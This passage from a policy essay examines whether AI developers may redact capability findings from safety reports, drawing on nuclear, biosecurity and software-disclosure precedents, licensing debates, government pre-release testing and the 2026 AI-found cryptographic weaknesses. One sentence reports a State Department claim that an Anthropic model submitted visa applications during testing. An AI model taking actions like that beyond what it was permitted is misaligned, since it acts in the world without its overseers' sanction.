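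An auditor might read everything, but the company chooses the auditor and can presumably replace one who causes trouble. Regulators also take money from the companies they supervise. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new office, and reactor operators' fees cover most of the NRC's budget, but an operator can't dismiss the NRC.

The administration has also asked developers for information directly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Officials could learn from capability findings what might go wrong, beyond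 the past failures covered in incident reports.

#### Testing before release

The June executive order lets developers volunteer their models for government testing before release. In August the White House went through a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

Here officials get the model, which can be more useful than an unredacted report. They can repeat the developer's tests and try others the developer never thought of. But they may not learn which result alarmed the developer's staff. If they receive only the version with safeguards, they could also underestimate what the model can do without them.

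The order gives officials no power to stop a release, but the government has other powers. Forlini writes that the export controls imposed in June "effectively took" Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. This was close to suspending a licence, so American developers do answer to the government to some extent, but without a settled procedure. The select agent law sets out in advance how a laboratory can lose its registration and how it can appeal, whereas the public doesn't know what a model would have to do to fail the government's tests.

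A Semafor commentary defends secret tests, while granting that nobody approves medicines or cars by secret methods and that secrecy here doesn't inspire confidence. It argues that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because the science of testing models is immature and no test can certify one as safe. On this view, the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, including cyber capabilities it would want to keep private anyway.

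Outside researchers could help improve the AI tests, so the tests' immaturity is a poor reason to keep them secret. A better reason would be that a published test is easier to game. The NRC's design basis threat is a partial precedent, because its details are also secret. But the NRC publishes the general rule, and Congress and the courts can examine the agency's actions. Similarly, the public could learn which kinds of ability the AI tests cover and what happens after a failure, without seeing the questions.

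#### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies give some outside evaluators extensive access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

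Anthropic likened its arrangement to resident bank examiners. The access is fairly similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. METR has no such authority, though it can criticise Anthropic in public, which matters to a company that depends on its reputation. Public criticism is weakest when the most important evidence is confidential, as in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, from which the company cut much of the material. Readers then have METR's word that it saw the evidence, which is better than having only Anthropic's, but there is no official with the power to act on it.

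### How software manages without licences

Software makers have never needed a licence, yet they keep unpatched flaws secret with fairly general approval. If the fourth premise were strictly necessary, coordinated vulnerability disclosure would be indefensible. Such disclosure works tolerably well because other things partly substitute for a regulator.

The first is an identifiable maker. Whoever finds a flaw in Firefox knows that Mozilla can fix it. A deadline then gives the maker a reason to hurry. CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline is negotiable, but the maker can't extend it indefinitely by staying silent. The deadline is credible because the finder normally works for somebody else and can publish without the maker's permission. It can put pressure on a software company, much as an NRC order does on a plant. Other researchers can then examine the patched program to check whether the repair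 worked.

These substitutes do not always work. A deadline achieves little if the maker has gone out of business or if a volunteer project has more reports than it can handle. The substitutes also suit repairs that take weeks, and would do less for a reactor that needed a new building.

When a finding concerns a hosted AI model, there is an identifiable maker who can change the model. The maker of an open-weight model is also known, but can't change the copies other people hold. When the finding concerns biology, much of the repair falls to DNA suppliers and health agencies, which had no part in making the model.

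The redaction clauses in California and New York set no deadline for publishing the redacted information, whereas a software embargo ends with publication. The only time period in the clauses is the five years for which a developer must keep the full text, after which the developer may destroy it.

Outsiders can publish independent findings only about released models. A developer's own staff usually make the most sensitive findings, on versions without safeguards or on models that nobody else has. The same company then builds the model, makes the finding and decides when to publish it, and no outsider has an independent copy of the result to publish if the company delays. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI partly address this, but their agreements let the company redact what they publish.

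Employees are another possible check. California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and from 2027 the state's attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports every year. A protected employee who has read the full text and thinks a redaction conceals a serious danger could tell an official. The complaint about Peach Bottom also came from inside the industry. This check is valuable, but it depends on one person's willingness to take a risk, and it doesn't routinely show officials what companies withhold.

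Developers could adopt the missing parts of the software system without a new law. A company could set a date for reconsidering each redaction and let an evaluator with the full text decide whether to keep it. The evaluator would need the right to publish if the company missed the date, because otherwise the date would be another voluntary commitment.

### The case for requiring a licence

The argument for making secrecy depend on a licence starts from the company's conflict of interest in deciding what to redact. Some passages would help an attacker, some would embarrass the company, and some would do both. Readers of the public version can't tell which kind were removed. An official with the full text could, and a licence would give that official a way to respond, such as delaying a release until the safeguards improved.

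A shared regulator would also protect the more candid companies. At present, a developer that publishes an alarming result may look more dangerous than a competitor that found the same thing and left it out of its public report. An official who had read both companies' full reports would know that both had the same result.

A regulator wouldn't have to check every redaction. Suppose a company makes 20 unjustified redactions over several reports, and the regulator examines a random tenth of all redactions. If it recognises every unjustified redaction it examines, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. That would deter a company if the penalty were large enough, but a fine of $1 million probably isn't.

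This calculation holds without a licence, because spot checks need only a duty to file the full text and a serious penalty, and the EU already has something close to both. A licence adds the power to refuse permission before release. That power may matter little for a hosted model, since a regulator can order the company to withdraw the model later, although harm may occur in the meantime. It is decisive for an open-weight model, because a regulator can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The case for a full licence is therefore strongest for developers that intend to publish their models' weights. For most others, a duty to file would achieve much of the same result.

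### The case against

One objection is that companies would come to influence the regulator. The NRC left certain weapons out of its security standard because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. An AI regulator would start from a weaker position because, as the Semafor commentary points out, the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does. An official who has to ask the company what a passage means can't easily dispute the company's reasons for cutting it. Worse, official approval could make a bad redaction harder to challenge, since journalists and legislators would hear that the proper authority had already reviewed it.

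The older fields have some protection against this. The select agent law gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and the NRC's hearing rules can let an opponent of a plant read protected documents. A licensing law for AI could include both protections. Current American arrangements for AI give critics no equivalent procedure for contesting a redaction.

Licensing would also concentrate power in one office, which would hold the most dangerous findings from every developer and be an obvious target for spies. Its own government might also want to use the findings. The Semafor commentary describes early knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities as a strategic benefit, but an agency that hopes to exploit a weakness has a reason not to warn the people who could fix it. The AI regulator would need to be separate from the intelligence agencies, but the June order gives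 the National Security Agency a central role in the testing.

A government could also use a licence to punish a company it disliked. Basu describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "MAGA bogeyman", and the government took Anthropic's models off the market in June. This is not evidence that politics lay behind the export controls, and officials did let the models return. But if the licensing criteria were secret, outsiders would find it very hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, and any licence meant to justify secrecy should have them.

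A licence also wouldn't reach some developers. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated in New York, and the heavier duties in both states apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A foreign developer can release an open-weight model without asking an American official. This is a serious objection to licensing as a way of controlling who has dangerous AI. It is a much weaker objection to making a licence a condition of secrecy, because American officials can still learn what American companies have withheld, even if a foreign company tells them nothing.

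A company within the regulator's jurisdiction might also avoid the condition by having fewer findings to withhold. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but each company largely decides in its own framework what to test and how thoroughly. If filing an alarming result could delay a release, a company would have a reason to test less, unless the regulator also set minimum tests.

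## General knowledge withheld in nuclear physics and biology

The four premises come from fields that guard particular sites and products. A defender of redaction can reply that AI should instead be compared with physics and biology, where researchers have withheld facts about nature. Those facts did not concern any single plant or laboratory, and in most cases nobody could fix them as they would a security flaw. If the researchers were right to withhold them, a developer may be right to withhold a capability finding, even though it is very different from a patrol schedule.

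This reply is stronger than a defence of the reactor comparison because it is consistent with everything the critics say about specificity. How well it succeeds depends on what those scientists withheld and why their secrecy worked or failed.

### The fission papers

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, these might split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which could perhaps make an extremely powerful bomb possible.

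The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that in 1935 Szilard suggested physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Early in 1939 he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality.

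By mid-March, groups at Columbia and in Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi gave way to Szilard and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a plan for handling later results. Authors would submit papers as usual to establish who was first, journals would delay printing them, and copies would circulate among cooperating laboratories in four countries.

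British physicists agreed to the plan, but the French refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this kind of reasoning, but Joliot had no way to make the others keep to the pact.

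The second attempt to withhold papers succeeded. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how American physicists began withholding papers in early 1940, after a government committee had shown no interest in controlling them. In June, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a review through the National Research Council. His committee sent sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers, and journals were to publish them eventually with their original dates. The United States was not yet at war, and no official had ordered the physicists to do this.

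By then much of the basic physics was public, including the fact that fission releases neutrons. The withheld papers covered later steps. One reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. Another, by Louis Turner of Princeton, concerned a way to make the element later named plutonium. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got a wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. Quist thinks knowing the American result might have changed their program significantly. That is plausible but uncertain, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the error to impurities, and the army may have rejected graphite because purifying it cost too much.

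The secrecy also backfired in a way nobody had foreseen. In early 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading fission researchers no longer appeared in American and British journals. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin urging work on a uranium bomb. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts the episode, drawing on the historian David Holloway's work. Readers could draw the same inference from selective redactions in a safety report.

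The secrecy around the discovery of plutonium lasted about five years, and the people who had imposed it were able to end it after the war. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) draws on letters from the spring of 1946, when John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, sent 18 withheld papers and letters to be printed. Two of these reported the discovery of plutonium. The journal had received them in January and March 1941 and published them in April 1946. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, agreed that further delay would only hold up research. Richard Tolman, who had led the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, told Tate that no law required him to consult anyone, though doing so would be prudent.

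### The Smyth Report and the Soviet bomb

Tate thought the papers contained nothing that the Smyth Report had not already indicated, which gave him another reason to publish. The US government had released this account of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It described the project's organisation and scientific principles, but technical specifications and some fundamental physical properties of the heavy elements stayed classified.

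Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania quickly tested how well the government could keep the two apart. They held seminars on the report, worked out what they could from it and the open literature, and sent a book of the results to a publisher in early 1946. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that their department's chairman wrote in the introduction that any physicist in the world who took the time could have done the same. He was partly making a political point against secrecy, but the exercise supported his claim. Readers could learn from the report which approaches had succeeded and avoid trying the ones that had failed.

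The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Its scientists had the Smyth Report and a description of the American plutonium bomb from spies, so the test is poor evidence about how long it takes to rediscover a secret independently. It shows that a rival with stolen plans still needed several years for the industrial work of finding uranium, building a reactor and separating the plutonium.

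### Secret from the moment of creation

After the war, the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. But senators found it hard to separate the two, and in early 1946 they learned of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada. The final Act dropped the distinction and created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish.

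Ordinary documents become classified when an official decides they should be secret, but Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, so lawyers call it "born classified" or "born secret". Quist points out that officials can only take information out of the category, since anything that meets the definition is already in it. This applies regardless of where the information came from. Galison (2010) notes in *Secrecy in Three Acts* that a scientist with a private laboratory, no government money and no access to secrets could go to prison for publishing results with "reason to believe" that they would injure the United States.

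Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data covers a field of knowledge wherever it appears, while Safeguards Information protects identified facilities. Restricted Data is therefore the better legal precedent for defending secrecy about AI capabilities.

Even the Act's supporters did not expect it to protect the knowledge for long. The Senate committee that wrote the bill described America's knowledge as "secrets of nature" that other nations "can and will discover". The Act allowed a death sentence for some offences in peacetime. James Newman, who had been the committee's counsel, thought the penalties absurd and wrote that "terror at the loss of the 'secret' is a tribal fear".

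The Commission released information in stages. In 1948 it released most basic research but continued to restrict information on fission, weapons and the properties of the heaviest elements. A new Act in 1954 let private companies see some Restricted Data so that they could develop nuclear power. Weapon design is still Restricted Data.

Officials were less sure of the law's scope than its wording suggests. In the 1960s the Commission drafted a regulation for Restricted Data that private companies produced on their own. A Justice Department lawyer replied in 1965 that the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied to such data. The Commission revised the draft repeatedly, never issued it, and went back to controlling companies through contracts.

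### A student's design and a magazine article

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. He wanted to show that almost any intelligent person could do it, and that the government therefore needed to guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* reports that the government classified his paper and made it illegal to distribute. Nobody built or tested the design, so it is weaker evidence than Phillips suggested. But three young physicists had managed something similar in a 1964 government experiment, and together the two cases make it hard to believe that secrecy about the general principles kept people from making a simple bomb.

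Howard Morland, a freelance writer, interviewed scientists and read public sources to work out how the hydrogen bomb functions. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check his article for accuracy. The department replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government went to court. On March 26 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

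Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, found that the article contained ideas vital to a hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He did not think it would let anyone build the bomb at home, since that required "a large, sophisticated industrial capability" and many skilled people. But it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by sparing it "blind alleys". As an example of such mistakes, he noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an elementary step out of their chain-reaction equation, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

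The magazine argued that other countries would get the bomb anyway. Warren accepted that this might be true, but thought that delaying them could still matter with such a weapon. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren rested the decision largely on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. This reasoning can justify almost anything unless the judge also asks how likely the disaster is. If a war would be ten million times worse than the censorship, even a one-in-a-million chance of causing it would justify banning the article. Warren did find that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable" harm, but the harm he described, that some countries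 might get the bomb sooner, was not immediate.

To fit the case into earlier law, Warren compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime. AI developers draw the same kind of analogy with reactors, and it has the same weakness. A description of how hydrogen bombs work remains true, unlike a report of a regiment's location, which concerns one target and goes out of date when the regiment moves.

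The injunction lasted about six months. In August, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter containing substantially the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The government obtained an order to stop one newspaper from printing it, but the order did not cover *The Madison Press Connection*, which published the letter on September 16. The Justice Department gave up the next day because the basic secrets were out. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) on October 1, so no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The government later agreed not to prosecute anyone.

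Warren had pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. In the 47 years since, only India and North Korea have publicly claimed to have tested one. This suggests that a lack of public information was not the main thing holding other countries back. It does not prove that the article was harmless, because nobody knows who read it or how much it helped them.

### Bird flu and botulinum toxin

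In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned the court that similar conflicts would arise over other technologies. Its example was recombinant DNA research, which might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish and also raise policy questions that the public needed to discuss.

Such a conflict arose in 2011 over two studies of H5N1 bird flu. Groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus in the laboratory so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The natural virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

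The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details would receive them separately, but nobody managed to set up a system for this. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, partly because selective release seemed impractical.

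The board met again in March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full, and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so. Most members now thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that the data could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about half a year after the board announced its first recommendation.

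The board could only advise. The one binding control came from the Dutch government, which required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad. He applied under protest and received it in April. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused this kind of experiment for a year, which addressed the dangers of both laboratory accidents and published methods.

The botulinum case went more smoothly. In 2013 scientists at California's health department reported that bacteria from an infant with botulism produced what seemed to be a new type of toxin, which they called type H. Because they found that the available antitoxins did not work well against it, they published the discovery but withheld the toxin gene's sequence until someone had developed a treatment.

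The sequence became public by the end of 2014. Other laboratories had found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types, and work published in 2015 showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, so the original reason for secrecy was mistaken. Withholding the sequence may have made the mistake harder to correct, because outside researchers could not directly compare the sequence with those of known toxins.

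### How well these cases fit the four premises

None of these secrets concerned one target, so none satisfies the first premise. The table compares the cases on the other three.

| Case | Could anyone repair the danger? | Did others find it? | Who could enforce the secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | No | Yes, in several countries | Nobody, until the government took over the work |
| Hydrogen bomb design | No | Yes, four other countries by 1979, and Morland and Hansen in outline | Courts, under the Atomic Energy Act |
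| H5N1 papers | Partly, with vaccines and surveillance | Two groups reached similar results at about the same time | The journals, and Dutch export officials for one paper |
| Type H sequence | Yes, with an antitoxin | Yes, once other laboratories studied the strain | The scientists who found it |

The type H case comes closest to the argument's account of defensible secrecy, because the scientists were waiting for a particular remedy, which gave the secrecy a natural end. The fission papers are furthest from it because they satisfied none of the four premises. Yet few people would now say that Fermi's group should have published the graphite measurement in 1940, so the premises are not necessary for secrecy to be justified.

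The physicists who kept fission research secret had other justifications, though. They feared a particular enemy with excellent scientists and expected a war, and their reason for secrecy ended with that war. An AI developer that cites them as a precedent would need to name a comparable danger and say when it would end.

The objection is also weak because, in most of these cases, the public learned the general finding and only the method stayed secret. The public knew that hydrogen bombs worked. Even at its strictest, the biosecurity board wanted the journals to report that altered H5N1 could spread between ferrets, and the California scientists announced the new toxin themselves. A finding such as "This model significantly helps novices with virology" is closer to the general findings the biologists published than to the details they withheld.

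The graphite result is different because the fact that carbon works was the valuable part. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the finding that a particular training method works, which a competitor could use at once. A test result showing that a model has some ability is less similar, unless nobody had thought the ability possible.

### What made nuclear secrecy last

According to CERN Courier, Manhattan Project scientists at the Chicago laboratory that had worked on the first reactors tried to tell policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb would get out, and that many nations and even non-governmental groups could then make bombs if they had fissionable material. They concluded that the world needed international control of atomic energy.

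The material was very hard to produce. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, wartime engineers separated the useful form of uranium by pushing a gas through porous barriers. Galison writes that the gas had to pass through about 5,000 times, for a yield of roughly a kilogram a day. A country that wanted to copy this needed a huge factory and a great deal of electricity, which its neighbours might well notice.

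Keeping a bomb design secret matters most where control of the bomb material has failed. Suppose a country needs eight years to produce the material and three to work out the design, and does both at once. It will have a bomb in eight years whether or not somebody publishes the design. If an ally gives it the material after one year, the design becomes the slower task, and publication could save it up to two years.

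The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set up inspections of nuclear material but did not try to control atomic information. The House committee's report describes this as a concession that the knowledge was already effectively public.

In 1960 several American companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, a method of enriching uranium that might work in small, cheap plants that were easy to hide. The Atomic Energy Commission soon extended its secrecy rules to cover the companies' private research. It was relying on secrecy at a time when it feared that controlling factories might no longer be enough.

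Nothing in biology limits attackers as much as the need for uranium limits bomb makers. An attacker still needs samples, equipment and practical skill, but many ordinary laboratories have these for legitimate reasons, and living agents can multiply. This may be why biologists found the H5N1 decision so difficult. If the papers did contain a usable method, a reader would have had an easier time making the virus than Morland's readers would have had building a hydrogen bomb.

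### Whether computer chips play the part of uranium

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) briefly likens chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear physics. The comparison partly holds for chips, because developers need very large numbers of advanced chips to train the strongest models, few companies can make them, and the data centres are hard to hide. A government could in principle count chips, limit their export and inspect where they go.

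But enriched uranium is a physical part of the weapon and can't be copied, whereas the chips used to train a model don't become part of it. Once training has finished, anyone who obtains the model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost and run them on far less hardware than training required.

The amount of hardware needed for a given ability also falls as methods improve, whereas physics sets a lower limit on the material needed for a bomb. If a capability costs $900 million to train today and the cost falls by two thirds each year, it will cost $100 million after two years and about $11 million after four. These figures are illustrative, but if costs were falling in a similar way, one would expect a short diffusion lag. Chips also have many ordinary uses, so inspectors would find it harder to spot a dangerous buyer.

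Hardware can therefore delay new capabilities and limit how many developers reach them first, but it does much less to stop a capability from spreading afterwards. A physical barrier supported nuclear secrecy for decades, whereas one supports secrecy about an AI capability for perhaps months, or a few years if developers keep the parameters secure. The nuclear precedent is less useful to AI developers than it appears, because secrecy alone did not produce its good record.

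### Applying the Atomic Energy Act to AI

The nuclear law may apply directly to one kind of AI capability. Zhang and Henderson argue that the rules on Restricted Data could already cover AI models, because the category applies regardless of where information comes from. If a model worked out the design of a nuclear weapon from public sources, as Phillips and Morland tried to do, the result could be Restricted Data even if the model's training set contained no secret documents. If the model then gave the design to a user, its developer might be communicating Restricted Data.

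They distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. A company can filter a hosted model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Filters are very hard to enforce on an open-weight model. If someone could retrieve the design from its parameters, some or all of the parameters might have been "born secret" during training.

The developer would also need to have had reason to believe the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think this might be easy to show. Warren seems to have inferred it largely from the danger of the article itself, and AI companies have often warned publicly that their models might help with weapons. Zhang and Henderson cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that such risks were getting substantially closer.

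If courts accepted that last step, a company that published a warning about nuclear risks would be giving prosecutors evidence, and would have a weaker defence than a company that never tested for them. Congress could prevent this by protecting developers who test and report in good faith. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and to give smaller developers, as well as large ones, a proper way to have their models tested. Developers need this help because they can't easily tell whether a model's answer matches a secret they are not allowed to know.

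The legal argument is plausible but untested. It relies heavily on a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, in a case that ended before any appeals court could decide it. The Justice Department's doubts in the 1960s about privately produced data also remain unresolved. The Act covers only nuclear matters, so it gives the government no power over findings about biology or hacking. It is also unclear whether the Act would cover a sentence in a safety report stating that a model gives nuclear help, since that sentence contains no data about weapons.

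Mark and Scher consider a broader law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which agencies could classify AI research itself. They describe such classification as sound policy but expect it to face serious constitutional problems. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too. An order that stopped researchers from publishing would be a classic prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That would be easier for one dangerous protocol than for a general line of research. A finding that a class of models has become more capable would be harder still to suppress by law, though the test doesn't apply to a company that omits the finding voluntarily.

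Zhang and Henderson argue that the law may apply to AI, but they question whether it should rely on restricting information at all. The government's theory already treated as secret what a student and a journalist had pieced together from public sources. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can soon use models to reconstruct the same secrets, governments should perhaps focus on later steps between the knowledge and the weapon.

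For nuclear weapons this is reassuring, because the later steps are difficult and governments have guarded them for decades. Phillips drew the same conclusion about plutonium in 1976. Biology offers less reassurance, because the later steps are easier and the closest equivalent to a guarded stockpile is a DNA supplier that checks its orders.

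## AI findings that expose specific weaknesses

Some AI findings expose a specific weakness, as a reactor's patrol schedule would, and also reveal a general fact, as the wartime graphite measurement did. In 2026, people using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in particular programs, and unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reason to keep each weakness secret because an attacker could use it. But the results also showed that AI models can find such weaknesses, which remains true after the individual flaws are patched.

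### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a computer check who sent them. Older methods depend on mathematical problems that nobody has known how to solve quickly. Large quantum computers might one day solve some of these problems, so the US standards institute, NIST, has issued replacements known as post-quantum cryptography.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are not an immediate threat.

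They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks.

The companies did not give a separate reason for each omission. They argued generally that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American laboratories are not the only ones making progress. This explains fairly well why they withheld algorithms and methods, but it is less clear why they withheld timelines. A rival might learn from a date how much searching the discovery took, but the public could also use it to judge how long the companies and the government knew before they warned anyone.

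VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, called the arrangement in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". According to the article's text, as reposted on the forum LessWrong by interstice (2026), private talks between the laboratories and the administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

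*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times account of the same request. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, reportedly wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed this. If the accounts are right, officials influenced AI developers without a settled procedure, as they had with the export controls in June.

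### A week of mixed signals

The public learned of the discoveries in a confusing order. On November 30, Anthropic published papers on a different subject, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new post-quantum standards. Two days later, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems* (Shao, 2026) quotes the agency as calling these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA said in a statement with two other US agencies that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

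Within three days, readers heard that AI had found a possible problem with the new standards, that they should hurry to adopt those standards, and that there was no immediate danger. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that it was not clear at first whether the NSA was referring to Anthropic's papers. In guidance published with its warning, the agency told operators to remove several older methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but it did not say anyone had broken them.

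Tangermann (2026) claimed more in the title *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* than the agency had in its notice. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to change algorithms quickly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blamed the lack of detail for increasingly dire speculation online. Nobody outside the small group that knew the details could tell whether the discoveries slightly weakened an algorithm or defeated it.

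Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave more useful information on December 3. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which would remain "the domain of national security". He thus let people know who might be able to use it, and so whether to worry about their bank accounts, without showing attackers where to look. The American agencies could have included a similar sentence in their first announcement.

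Investors reacted before they had any such reassurance. Bitcoin fell about 13 percent on December 3 and touched $50,926, its lowest price since August 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, an analyst at the investment company CoinShares, attributed much of the selling to the NSA's warning. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, also cites other causes: a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October and expectations of tighter monetary policy. Shares in security companies surged after eight large technology firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's advice, according to MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech warns* (2026).

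In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that by December 5 an unnamed US official was assuring them that people did not need to hoard food. Rumours that AI was about to defeat encryption were already spreading before the agencies spoke, so this doesn't show that the agencies should have kept quiet.

The official messages were also less contradictory than they seemed. A weakness that is years from practical use can still be a good reason to start repairs today if the repairs will also take years.

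### A flaw that nobody can patch

A weakness in an algorithm resembles an ordinary software flaw in being specific, since it concerns an identified design, though one that runs on a vast number of machines. Unlike a flaw that a software maker can correct in its program, the weakness lies in the mathematics, which nobody can correct. A bank can protect itself by changing to another algorithm, but the old one remains weak for everyone who still uses it.

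The repair therefore requires migrating systems, and organisations will finish at very different times. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, federal agencies must move key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031, and finish the rest by 2035. Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, which the NCSC did not change after the discovery. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Older equipment will take longer, and some owners will have to replace it.

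A software embargo usually lasts weeks or months. If the companies kept the algorithms secret until the end of 2030, they would be relying on nobody else finding the weaknesses for four years. At 5.76 percent a year, the lower rediscovery rate used earlier for software flaws, the chance that somebody else would find them in that time is about 21 percent. At 20 percent a year, it is about 59 percent. Mathematical weaknesses may be harder to find than software flaws, but people will also be searching for them with more capable models.

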